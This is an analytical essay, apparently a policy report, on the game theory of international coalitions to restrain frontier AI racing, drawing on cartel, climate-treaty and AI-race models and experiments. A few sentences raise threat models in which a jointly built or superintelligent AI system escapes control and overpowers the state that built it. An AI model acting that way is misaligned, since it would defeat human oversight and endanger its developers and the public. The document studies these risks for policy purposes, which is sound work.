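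Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, shows that a treaty can sustain cooperation when the threshold for catastrophe is known and the catastrophe is far worse than the cost of avoiding it. Countries then want to do their part as long as they expect the others to do theirs. If nobody knows the threshold, each contribution only slightly improves the odds of avoiding catastrophe, and countries are again tempted to free-ride.

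An experiment by Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found that even modest uncertainty about a threshold could make groups less likely to reach it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes the set-up. Groups of ten people could buy poker chips for a common pool, and every player lost €15 if the pool fell short of the threshold. When players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, 80% of groups reached it. When it could be anywhere from 145 to 155, 40% did. With a range of 140 to 160 or wider, no group succeeded.

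In their own experiment, Hurlstone and colleagues started groups of six with a very uncertain threshold and gave some groups a warning halfway through that narrowed the range. A warning that narrowed the threshold to within 10% increased cooperation, though it did not reliably prevent catastrophe. Narrowing it to within 30% was not enough. Estimates of how much untracked computing power would be dangerous are far less precise than 10%.

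Uncertainty about the threshold also justifies the straight-line formula. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, a coalition with coverage q has a probability q of reaching it, so the expected benefit is v × q, as before. If it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.7 and 1, the two powers, with coverage of 0.85, have an even chance of reaching it and gain 1.1 each. They can profit without knowing where the threshold is, but not if they are sure it lies above 0.85.

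### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats coverage as a single number, although it would change over the life of an agreement. If the outsiders' share grew from 0.15 to 0.45, the two powers would have 0.55 between them and lose 0.3 each. The formula also does not determine whether members stay.

Costs also change over time. In Gan's model of an agreement between two countries, chips keep accumulating during a pause, so a country that secretly resumes development reaches the frozen frontier sooner. After two years, the follower needs less than 6 months to catch up, down from 12. The other country has less time to respond, so it must pay for closer monitoring. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth after about 19 months. Halving the price of monitoring extends the agreement to nearly 32 months, and doubling it prevents any agreement. In the two-power example,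 monitoring is part of *a*, and the pair stops gaining once *a* reaches 5.9.

Secret development may also leave true coverage lower than members believe. If China signed but kept developing in secret, true coverage would be 0.55 and the United States would lose 0.3 without knowing it. If the United States cheated instead, China would lose 3.8. Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain between companies too. The longer rivals take to see a firm's new capabilities, the larger the lead it can build before they react, and the more attractive cheating becomes.

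Finally, the formula assumes that the coalition is harmless. Members might pool their work in a single global project, which *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers as a way to balance development against safety research. The paper warns that such a project could become powerful relative to any single signatory state. The project could also build a system that escapes its control. If it added 5 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, each of the two powers would expect to lose 5, more than the 3.9 it gains from their restraint.

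## Would a profitable coalition hold together?

In the two-power example, the United States and China each gain 3.9 by holding back together. But if China left and the United States carried on alone, China would gain 4.4 from the lower risk without holding back itself. The coalition is profitable but may not be stable. Whether China would leave depends on what it expects the United States to do next.

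### Tests for leaving and joining

The standard tests come from the study of cartels. d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, consider an industry in which some firms agree to produce less and so push up the price. Firms outside the cartel sell at the same high price without limiting their output, so they earn more than the members do. A cartel with k members is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving:

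outsider's profit with k − 1 members ≤ member's profit with k members

It is externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining:

member's profit with k + 1 members ≤ outsider's profit with k members

A stable cartel, like any stable coalition, passes both tests. A firm may not gain by leaving even if outsiders earn more than members, because its departure weakens the cartel and lowers the price. It has to compare its present profit with what outsiders would earn after it left.

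With a finite number of identical firms, some stable cartel always exists. It can be found by starting with a single firm and adding others for as long as the next one gains by joining. The process stops when no outsider would gain by joining or every firm is a member. Because the firms are identical and the last one gained by joining, no member would gain by leaving. The resulting cartel may be small. In the paper's worked example, it has three members in an industry of four firms and also in one of four thousand.

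Economists began applying these tests to environmental treaties in the early 1990s. No court can force a country to join a treaty or stay in it, so the treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning its members stay because they want to. Carraro (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, concluded that stable coalitions exist but tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that such treaties can do little when many countries share the resource.

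A report from the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, applies Barrett's model to ten identical countries. Coalition members choose the pollution cuts that are best for the coalition, while each outsider chooses the cuts that are best for itself.

| Members | Each member's payoff | Each outsider's payoff | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
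| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

A member of a group of three gets 4,600, the same as it would get if it left and the other two continued, so it has no reason to leave. A member of a group of four gets 5,600 but could get 6,200 by leaving. The treaty therefore stops at three members and captures only 12% of the gain available from full cooperation.

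### Small coalitions or small gains

A simpler model shows where the limit comes from. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998), each country either cooperates or doesn't. Suppose cooperating costs a country 4 and benefits every country, including itself, by 3. One country acting alone loses 1, and two acting together gain 2 each, so k is 2. If a third joins, each member gets 5, but any of them could get 6 by leaving, because the other two would still profit from carrying on. In a coalition of two, a member that leaves gets nothing, because the other would stop too. With five countries, two cooperate and three free-ride, although each would get 11 if all five cooperated.

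In this model, the stable coalition is always the smallest profitable one. Its size is the first whole number above the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit to each country. This leads to Barrett's most pessimistic conclusion, that a self-enforcing treaty can be large only when there is little to gain from it. For example, if there are 150 countries and cooperating costs 149 and benefits each country by 1, all 150 must join before any member profits, so all 150 sign and each gains 1. If cooperating instead costs 4 and benefits each country by 3, only two countries sign, although full cooperation would have given each of the 150 a gain of 446.

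"Gain" here means the improvement over what countries would do without a treaty. Barrett argues that cooperation to protect the ozone layer had a small gain because a ban on the chemicals was worth so much more than it cost that every industrial country would have wanted one anyway. The harder tasks were bringing in poorer countries and keeping production from moving to non-members. A treaty on AI would likewise add little if the danger were so obvious that each power would stop building it regardless of the others.

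Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, show that these results depend on the assumed costs. The FAO's example assumes that each further unit of pollution costs steadily more to cut. Karp and Simon prove that no stable coalition has more than three members if every unit cut is worth the same and the cost of the next unit rises at a constant or increasing rate. But economic theory only requires that the cost of the next unit does not fall. If it rises quickly at first and then more slowly, a stable coalition can be any size.

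One of their examples involves countries that burn coal and could switch to gas or to solar power. With some invented figures, suppose that gas removes half of a country's emissions at a cost of 0.75, solar removes all of them at a cost of 4.9, and removing one country's entire emissions is worth 1 to every country. A coalition of eight does best with gas. A ninth member makes solar worthwhile, and each of the nine then gains 4.1. If one leaves, the other eight go back to gas and the leaver gets 4.0, so it is better off staying. The nine hold together because one departure makes all the others do less. (Two countries using gas are also stable, so which coalition forms may depend on where negotiations start.)

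However, the larger coalition is fragile. If solar costs 5.1, each of the nine gains 3.9 by staying but could get 4.0 by leaving. Karp and Simon stress that stability can depend on such small differences. The required change in costs can also be drastic. In another of their examples, further cuts become cheaper beyond a certain point. For the FAO's ten countries to form a stable coalition this way, every country would have to raise its cuts from 360 units to at least 2,920 when the tenth joined. Under the FAO's own assumptions, each country's cuts would rise to 400.

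Restraint on AI also comes in degrees, such as shared safety tests, a cap on the size of training runs, and a complete halt. If members would retreat from a halt to a cap as soon as one of them left, each would have more reason to stay than the simplest models imply. Nobody has measured the costs of these measures well enough to say whether the effect would be large.

### Why the smallest coalition can be the strongest

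The stability tests don't specify what the remaining members do after one leaves. Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, assume in their basic version that the others stay in the coalition. If the United States stayed and kept restraining itself, China would get 3.9 inside the coalition and 4.4 outside, so it would leave. But the United States would lose 0.3 by continuing alone, which makes its threat to quit credible. China is therefore choosing between 3.9 if it stays and nothing if it leaves.

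China is a pivotal member, meaning that if it left, the coalition would become unprofitable for the rest and dissolve. The United States is also pivotal, because China would lose 3.8 by carrying on alone. Even if China did carry on, the United States would have no incentive to leave, because it would get only 2.4 from outside the coalition.

The rest of the world would not be pivotal if it joined the United States and China. Each of the three would gain 6.0 in a coalition of everyone. If the rest of the world left, the United States and China would continue because they would still gain 3.9 each by doing so. The rest of the world would then gain 6.8 without contributing, so it would leave.

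By the same logic, anything that makes restraint worthwhile for the United States alone also removes its threat to quit. The table shows what happens if all the actors agree on a different chance of catastrophe and the rest of the example stays the same.

| Chance of catastrophe | Each power's gain together | China's gain if only the US holds back | US gain alone | Who holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
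| 8% | 2.5 | 3.5 | −1.2 | Both |
| 10% | 3.9 | 4.4 | −0.3 | Both |
| 11% | 4.6 | 4.8 | 0.1 | Only the US |
| 13% | 5.9 | 5.7 | 1.0 | Both |

At 11%, the United States would hold back whatever China did, so China leaves. The United States ends up with 0.1 instead of 4.6, even though the danger, and therefore the value of restraint, has gone up. At 13%, China's own share of the risk is large enough that it prefers to hold back even though the United States would do so anyway. The pair fails only between about 10.7% and 12.1%. A fall in the cost of restraint can have the same effect. If the fixed cost to the United States dropped from 2 to 1.6 in the original example, it would gain 0.1 by holding back alone, so China could leave without changing what the United States did.

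The United States could pay China to stay. At 11%, a payment of 0.3 would make staying slightly better for China than leaving, and the United States would still get 4.3. Carraro's 1993 paper found that transfers like this can enlarge a coalition, but only with some form of commitment. Carraro and Siniscalco later noted that less commitment is needed when countries differ. Here the United States would have no reason to back out, since it would get only 2.6 if it left and China held back alone.

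### Who might take the place of a leaver

China's choice is between 3.9 and nothing only if no one else would take its place. In the example, the United States and the rest of the world could form a profitable coalition without China, gaining 1.8 each. China would then get 5.6 as an outsider, compared with 3.9 as a member. The United States might say in advance that it would accept no substitute for China, but once China had left, keeping that promise would mean giving up its gain of 1.8.

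The rest of the world reasons in the same way. It gets 6.8 if China joins the United States and 1.8 if it has to join instead. China and the rest of the world therefore each want the other to join, and each may hold out in the hope that the other gives way. Carraro and Siniscalco describe treaty-making in general as a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A country does best to stay out once enough others have joined, but to join if too few have.

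Whether everyone cooperates can depend on how many regions there are, because each region predicts what the others will do if it leaves. *Coalitional Power and Public Goods* (Ray and Vohra, 2001) models regions that form binding agreements to control pollution, one agreement after another. With four regions, one can stay out knowing that the other three will work together. Its payoff is then 9.5, compared with 8 if all four cooperate, so full cooperation fails. With five regions, one that leaves can expect the remaining four to split into a group of three and a region on its own. Its payoff would be 10.5, compared with 12.5 if it stayed, so all five cooperate. Full cooperation fails again with six or seven regions and returns with eight.

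Leakage can make China harder to replace. At 50% leakage, the United States can profit only if China takes part. The two powers then gain just 1.4 each, but this smaller gain is more secure. Adding allies to an American coalition makes China easier to replace, because the better the coalition works without China, the less China loses by staying out.

### Minimum-participation clauses

The Kyoto and Paris agreements took effect only after enough countries had joined, which protected early signatories. Such conditions can also deter free-riding, because a country whose signature is needed to meet the threshold must choose between joining the treaty and having no treaty.

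Carraro and Siniscalco point out that if any departure ends the agreement, every profitable coalition is stable. They cite the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union, as an agreement with such a unanimity rule. However, the threat to end the agreement isn't credible if the other members would be better off ignoring the rule. Suppose an AI treaty required the United States, China and the rest of the world to join, and the rest of the world refused. The two powers could give up 3.9 each or sign a new treaty between themselves. They would presumably sign, and the rest of the world would know this in advance.

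In Barrett's model, the minimum that works is therefore k. Barrett adds that most treaties end up with more parties than their clauses require, which suggests that the clauses mainly help countries to coordinate. An entry-into-force clause also applies only at the start. To keep members from leaving later, a treaty would have to lapse when a pivotal member withdrew.

The clause's wording matters when several countries could fill the last place. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, study groups that need a fixed number of contributors but have no way of agreeing who they should be. Each member contributes with a probability that depends on the chance of being pivotal. If two contributors are enough and contributing costs a fifth of what the good is worth, their equations give a 96% chance of success in a group of three and a 79% chance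 in a group of ten. If six contributors are needed at the same cost, nobody contributes in a group of more than 22. A clause that names the United States and China avoids this problem, whereas one that requires "any two major AI powers" gives each a reason to wait for the others.

Real treaties are larger than most of these models predict. Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* reports that the average environmental agreement has 25 members and that more than three-quarters have more than five. But the FAO report concludes that a treaty with a great many signatories is unlikely to require much more of them than they would have done anyway.

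Harstad offers a more optimistic explanation. Suppose a treaty limits emissions but not investment in clean technology. If a country stays out, the others expect it to return soon, so they sign only a short agreement. Members then invest less, because a country with plenty of clean technology will face demands for deeper cuts in the next round of talks. The lower investment also hurts the absent country, which gives it a reason to join from the start. The threat of a short agreement is credible because the remaining members would prefer one if a country stayed out. Under some conditions, this can sustain even full cooperation.

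A member can also stay in the treaty and cheat. Barrett argues that if a coalition can deter members from leaving, it can deter open cheating too, because the worst a cheater can do is behave like a country that has left. This argument doesn't apply to secret cheating, because the other members don't know to respond.

### Could a small group bring in the rest?

In the problems discussed so far, outsiders have less reason to act once others do, but in some problems they have more. *Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004) considers airlines that can pay to screen baggage for bombs but also carry unscreened bags transferred from other airlines. Screening its own bags is worth less to an airline if a transferred bag may contain a bomb. The paper defines a minimum critical coalition as the smallest group whose decision to invest leads everyone else to invest too.

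In one example with three airlines, a bomb would cost an airline 1,000. Screening costs 85 for each of the first two airlines and 200 for the third, whose bags are the most dangerous. If the third does not screen, the other two would each pay at most 63 for screening, so no airline screens. The expected losses are then 433 for each of the first two and 352 for the third. If the third airline starts screening, the most the others would each pay rises to 90, so they screen too. Each airline then bears only the cost of its own screening, and all three are better off.

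This critical coalition has one member, but k is 2. If the third airline screened its bags and the others never followed, it would bear 390 in costs and expected losses, compared with 352 when nobody screens. Any two airlines would profit from screening together even if the remaining one did nothing. A group that can count on followers may therefore be smaller than the minimum profitable coalition, which by definition must profit without them.

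Heal and Kunreuther find that tipping cannot happen when one actor's effort makes another's less worthwhile. Their example, research whose results spill over to others, resembles published work on AI safety. Restraint among developers can tip if it is a stag hunt, where each developer is content to hold back as long as its rivals do.

In the two-power example, the race loss from joining shrinks as the coalition grows, because fewer rivals remain outside, but not by enough to bring in the rest of the world. If the rest of the world joined the two powers, it would gain 1.2 from the lower risk and bear a fixed cost of 2. If that cost were only 1, perhaps because countries without large AI programmes have little to inspect, it would gain a net 0.2 by following the two powers. It would still lose 1.6 by following the United States alone, so both powers would have to be members before it gained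 from joining.

Penalties can also change these sums. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members. Barrett considers these restrictions the treaty's main protection against free-riding, one that the Kyoto Protocol lacked.

### What happens in the laboratory

In an experiment reported in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl let players set up an institution that punishes members for failing to contribute to a public good. Players first decided whether to take part, participants then decided whether to put the institution into effect, and finally everyone chose how much to contribute. Standard theory allows institutions that cover only some of the players and let the others free-ride. Institutions formed, and they raised both contributions and the group's earnings, though not every time.

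But in an earlier version of the study, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2006) report that players were unwilling to put a partial institution into effect if it let others free-ride. A minimum profitable coalition lets others free-ride, and these players often gave up their own gain rather than allow this. In a later experiment, Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) found that institutions almost never formed when groups grew from four people to eight or twelve.

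The evidence on how many join is mixed. Karp and Simon cite this experiment, one by Burger and Kolstad (2009) and another by Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2009) as moderate support for the prediction that few will join in the simplest game. Other experiments find more cooperation than self-interest would produce. Kolstad describes a two-player prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 2 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator gets 1. Players chose to cooperate 15% of the time when mutual cooperation paid 4 each, 45% when it paid 5, and 70% when it paid 6. A larger joint gain made people much more willing to risk cooperating, even though defecting was more profitable in all three versions.

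People also vary a good deal in their willingness to contribute. In one public goods experiment that Kolstad cites, 23% of participants contributed nothing, while a review of several other experiments found that an average of 73% did so. Many of the rest were willing to contribute if others did. Cooperation increased when participants talked to one another and declined as the game was repeated.

In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, cooperation collapsed as the catastrophe threshold became less certain. This result matters most for pivotal members, because no member can be sure it is pivotal when the threshold is uncertain. If the United States and China did not know how much restraint would prevent a catastrophe, each could tell itself that leaving might make no difference.

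It is uncertain how much of this applies to governments. Kolstad warns that results for individuals don't necessarily carry over to countries. Barrett and Dannenberg's players stood to lose only a small sum and decided within one session. Governments can negotiate for years, inspect one another and make side payments, all of which should help. But states have nobody to reliably impose agreed penalties, as the experimenter does in an institution experiment. The percentages therefore don't show how likely Washington and Beijing are to reach an agreement.

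Resentment of free-riders probably carries over from climate treaties to AI safety. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that put new limits on developed countries and none on developing ones. The Senate objected to the unequal treatment itself as well as to the possible economic losses. A government that expects a similar vote at home may turn down a coalition that would leave its country better off.

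## How does the prize for winning the race change the answer?

The race loss, b, has been 6 in the two-power example so far. A government would set b much higher if it expected the first country with the most powerful AI to dominate all the others.

Doubling the prize, b, to 12 raises the coverage each member needs from 0.57 to 0.70. At b = 32 the requirement reaches 0.85, the combined coverage of the United States and China. So if both powers think that losing the race outright would be about a third as bad as a catastrophe, they would only break even if they held back together. If they think losing would be worse than that, holding back together would leave them worse off.

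| Race loss (b) | Coverage needed | Each power's gain if both hold back | Smallest profitable coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.45 | 4.4 | The United States alone |
| 6 | 0.57 | 3.9 | The United States and either partner |
| 20 | 0.79 | 1.8 | The United States and China |
| 40 | 0.88 | −1.2 | All three |

A larger prize doesn't harm a coalition of all three, because no outsider is left to keep building and win the race. Even at b = 40, each member would gain 6.0 if all three held back. A larger prize can also make the pair of the United States and China more secure. Above b = 12, the United States can no longer profit from a coalition with the rest of the world, so China can't leave and expect the rest of the world to take its place.

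The formula counts the prize only as something that members lose to outsiders. But a member that kept building while its partner waited might win the prize for itself. Models of AI races include this temptation explicitly.

### Two equal rivals

This literature began with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, teams can skimp on safety to go faster, and the winner's caution determines the chance of disaster. They also found, surprisingly, that teams may take greater risks when they know how far along their rivals are.

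Roussel and colleagues study two states that are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in almost every field. Each state either races, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, with none. A state's expected payoff is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C]

where s is its own level of safety (1 if it pauses and 0.85 if it races) and s′ is its rival's. W is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0, if the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, if the winner takes everything. C is the cost of losing control of the AI, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.

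Racing makes a state more likely to win, by an amount that depends on σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. At σ = 0.1, racing against a rival that has paused multiplies the odds of winning by about 4.5, so an even chance becomes 82%. The table gives the payoffs to one of two equal states when the winner takes everything.

| Cost of losing control (C) | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | Both race | It pauses, rival races |
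|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.13 | −0.06 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 |

At every value of C, the two states do better if both pause than if both race, so a coalition of two is always profitable. At C = 1, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each would do better still by racing while the other paused. Once C exceeds about 1.6, neither gains by racing alone, so two states that have paused will both stay paused, even if one could race without any response from the other. Above about 8.9, a state gains by pausing even while its rival races, so k falls from 2 to 1.

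A smaller prize lowers both thresholds for C. At W = 0.7, a mutual pause holds when C is above 0.8, and pausing alone is worthwhile when C is above 5.9. Both results depend on the ratio of the prize to the gap between a safe win and a catastrophe, W / (1 + C). A mutual pause holds if this ratio is below about 0.39, and pausing alone is worthwhile if it is below about 0.10.

Uncertainty can matter more than the prize. If σ doubles to 0.2 while the winner still takes everything, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. Cutting corners then raises a 50% chance of winning to only 68%, so there is less reason to do it.

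These figures may understate how much states would give up by holding back. In this model, states that pause still build superintelligence, but carefully, and one of them still wins. A ban with no end date would require both to give up the prize, and the thresholds don't show whether they would agree to that.

### When one rival is ahead

Roussel and colleagues distinguish four outcomes. When the rivals are equal, the only stable outcome below the lower threshold is "preemption", in which both race. Between the thresholds, the rivals are in a "trust" game, or stag hunt. Above the upper threshold, they are in "safe harmony", in which each pauses regardless of what the other does.

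The fourth outcome, "subversion", arises when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both raced or both paused, with σ = 0.1 and W = 1 as before. The leader has little to gain from racing, so it pauses once C exceeds about 1.4, whatever its rival does. The laggard has a 12% chance of winning if both pause, but 38% if it races while the leader pauses, so it keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6. Subversion occurs between those two values, where the leader pauses and the laggard exploits this by racing.

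In the two-power example, when the chance of catastrophe was 11%, the United States, like the leader here, could not credibly threaten to start racing again. But the laggard in this model also has a chance of winning the prize, so persuading it to stop might cost more.

### Does a bigger prize bring a bigger danger?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses a model with fewer variables. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to build AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If only one country accelerates, the other has a chance x, less than one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both payoffs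 fall by c.

Accelerating against a slower rival pays if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

With invented values of A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, the left-hand side is 24. If c is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If c is 30, each is willing to go slowly as long as the other does, although both accelerating is also stable. In either case, each country saves c if both hold back, so k is 2. It cannot be 1, because a single accelerating country brings the full cost on both, so a country that holds back alone gives up its chance of winning and still bears that cost.

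In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating. They accept, for the sake of argument, the two assumptions behind the case for racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their survival first. They identify three dangers of racing under those assumptions.

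Katzke and Futerman argue that racing carries three risks. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent might start a war by attacking data centres or chip factories before the project is finished. A system able to overpower a great power's armed forces could also escape control and overpower the state that built it. Whoever controlled the system at home would have too much power for democracy to survive. They conclude that states are in a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

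RAND's inequality allows for this outcome too. The disagreement is over whether c grows with A − B. Abraham and colleagues treat the two as independent and list this among their model's limitations, whereas Katzke and Futerman's argument implies that a more decisive prize is also more dangerous. If c were always a fixed fraction of A − B, the size of the prize would cancel out. With x = 0.2, the prisoner's dilemma would disappear whenever that fraction was above 0.3.

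The argument is strongest when the prize is a sudden and overwhelming advantage. A rival is much less likely to start a war over a large but gradual prize, such as a decade of faster economic growth. The third danger also may not deter the people who decide, because they could expect to be the ones in control.

Another group of models suggests that a shared danger may not restrain anyone. In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), the first lab to launch AGI receives

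(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the follower receives SπV − (1 − π)D. V is the value of AGI, S is the follower's share of it, π is the chance that the launch is safe, D is the damage if it isn't, and I is the cost of building it. A lab prefers going first to coming second if (1 − 2S)πV is greater than I. The damage has dropped out, because each lab suffers it no matter who launches.

Suppose π = 0.9, D = 50, I = 1 and the winner takes everything. Each lab then wants to go first once V exceeds 1.1, although a launch has a positive expected payoff only when V exceeds 6.7. At V = 3, the expected payoff is −3.3 for the lab that launches and −5 for the other, whereas both would get 0 if neither launched. If the labs agree to give the follower 40% of the value, neither rushes until V reaches 5.6, so an agreement to share the prize can partly substitute for an agreement to slow down.

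The damage cancels only because each lab assumes its rival will launch if it doesn't. A lab that could prevent the launch by agreeing with its rival would have good reason to take D into account. These models therefore differ much less on k than on whether the two labs would keep an agreement. In nearly all of them, two rivals gain by jointly holding back, but a larger prize gives each a stronger reason to break the agreement.

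### Racing and pacing over time

A state that breaks an agreement still needs time to win, so its rival may notice in time to respond. Abraham and colleagues consider a version with many rounds in which AGI could arrive in any of them. Both countries go slowly until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. With the numbers above and c = 10, the temptation of 24 applies only if AGI arrives before the other country reacts. If progress before AGI brings no reward, the agreement holds as long as the chance of AGI arriving that soon is below 42%. In practice, faster development often brings rewards before AGI, which makes an agreement harder to keep.

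Fudenberg and Koh work out what happens when two firms can change speed at any moment. Each chooses a speed between 0 and 1, while the safety threshold rises at a speed g. Firm i's profit is

e^(αA_i − βA_j)

where A_i is its own capability and A_j is its rival's. So α measures how quickly a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β how quickly its rival's progress lowers it. "Racing" means developing at full speed, and "pacing" means keeping level with the safety threshold. The danger of racing is summarised by an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing worth the same to the firms as it is under the risks they actually face.

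Two cutoffs separate three cases.

| Effective hazard | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff is the extra growth in profit that both firms get if they race together instead of pacing together. If the hazard is smaller than this, even a coalition of both firms would choose to race, so no profitable coalition exists. The upper cutoff is the extra growth that a firm gets from its own speed alone. If the hazard is larger than this, the leading firm would slow down for a while even against a rival committed to racing, because the leader's capability determines the danger until the rival catches up.

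In Fudenberg and Koh's example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 1/2, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9. Two firms that start level on the safety threshold each get 0.40 from pacing forever and 0.345 from racing forever, measured against their initial rate of profit. Pacing is worth 16% more, but neither firm can achieve it alone. If a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival never slows, the leader gets 0.3396 instead of 0.3448. This 1.5% loss is enough to keep both firms racing.

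The two parts of the prize have different effects. A larger α raises both cutoffs, so the technology has to be more dangerous before either firm or the pair would slow down. A larger β means that more of the winner's profit comes at the loser's expense, which lowers the first cutoff but doesn't change the second. If β rose from 1 to 1.5, pacing together would become worthwhile at a hazard of 0.25 instead of 0.5, because racing would add less to the two firms' combined profits. This gives the two firms a good reason to stop competing for the prize, provided nobody else can take it.

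Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever the leader is above the threshold, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the upper cutoff to 0.8, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. A single organisation could therefore make an agreement between the firms easier to reach by paying for this research. The effect is weaker if the danger builds gradually as the leader moves further above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh show that racing can then remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

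### Hidden development and slow detection

The previous results assume that each firm can see what the other is doing. But labs build and use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. The lead a firm builds in secret during the lag lasts until disaster strikes, even if its rival then races too.

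An agreement over a very dangerous technology can survive a much longer detection lag than one over a moderately dangerous technology. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing holds if the lag is no longer than about 0.6 units of time, which is long enough for a firm racing against a stationary rival to more than triple its profits. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit falls to about 0.09, in which time such a firm could raise its profits by only about a fifth. Below the lower hazard cutoff, pacing fails even with almost immediate detection, and above the upper cutoff it can survive any delay.

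This gives firms a reason to let outsiders see their unreleased models, because each can then trust the other to keep pace. Fudenberg and Koh suggest evaluators who work inside the companies, such as staff from METR, which tests frontier models.

A companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), examines detection when a halt is permanent. It assumes that danger comes from developing the technology further, so the danger ends when both firms have stopped. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point, because each knows that if it stops, the other will too. If firms learn of a halt too slowly, both may race until disaster is certain. In one numerical example, two firms that stop together get 10 times their current rate of profit, two that race forever get about 1.2 times, and a firm that stops while its rival never does gets 0.7 times. Even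 so, racing forever is an equilibrium if news of a halt takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average.

Doubts about the rival make matters worse. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that the other is rational, and otherwise expects it never to stop. If news is slow enough, two rational firms can still agree to stop at the same moment, because waiting to see whether the other has stopped would be too dangerous. As news gets faster, waiting becomes safer, so each firm prefers to let the other go first. In the same example, once the average delay falls below about 2.3 units, the firms can no longer sustain a simultaneous halt, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. Stopping first and relying on the other to follow becomes worthwhile only when the delay drops below about 0.6.

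Partial improvements in monitoring can therefore backfire when trust is low. *Racing to the Precipice* also finds that information can increase risk, but that finding concerns information about how far ahead a rival is. A coalition mainly needs to know whether its members have stopped. Inspectors could in principle confirm a halt without revealing everything a lab has achieved, though this may be difficult in practice.

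*Racing to Ruin* also finds that greater danger does not always favour restraint. If existing systems remain dangerous after development stops, a firm facing a high hazard has less future profit to protect. It stops only if its profits would grow more slowly than the increase in the hazard divided by the sum of the discount rate and the existing hazard. With a discount rate of 0.1, a hazard rising by 0.05 per unit of time and profits that would grow at a rate of 0.2, the firm stops when the existing hazard is 0.1 but continues when it is 0.4.

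### How people behave in a race

The models assume that players weigh costs and benefits correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually behave. They recruited 338 participants online and paired them, each playing a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

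The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, and tied players split the prize. But a winner who had played unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe moves, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. Participants were no more cautious with a 90% maximum than with a 60% one, and their general attitude to risk did not predict how they played.

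The payoffs help explain the first result. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose safe development would get 59 each. If both always chose unsafe development, each could expect 27 with a 60% maximum and only 7 with a 90% maximum. Against an opponent who always played safe, however, a single unsafe move won the whole prize. With a 90% maximum, that move carried only a 10% risk and had an expected payoff of 99. Even a severe penalty for constant risk-taking was a weak deterrent because a small advantage at the finish was worth so much.

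An unplanned follow-up analysis found that people mainly reacted to their opponents. When a player had just chosen safe development and the two were level, the odds that the player would choose unsafe development next were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just made an unsafe move. The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. When both had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe move fell by about a quarter with each step of lead in one version of the analysis, but the effect was not statistically significant in another. Neither result establishes cause and effect, since each player's moves depended on everything that had happened before.

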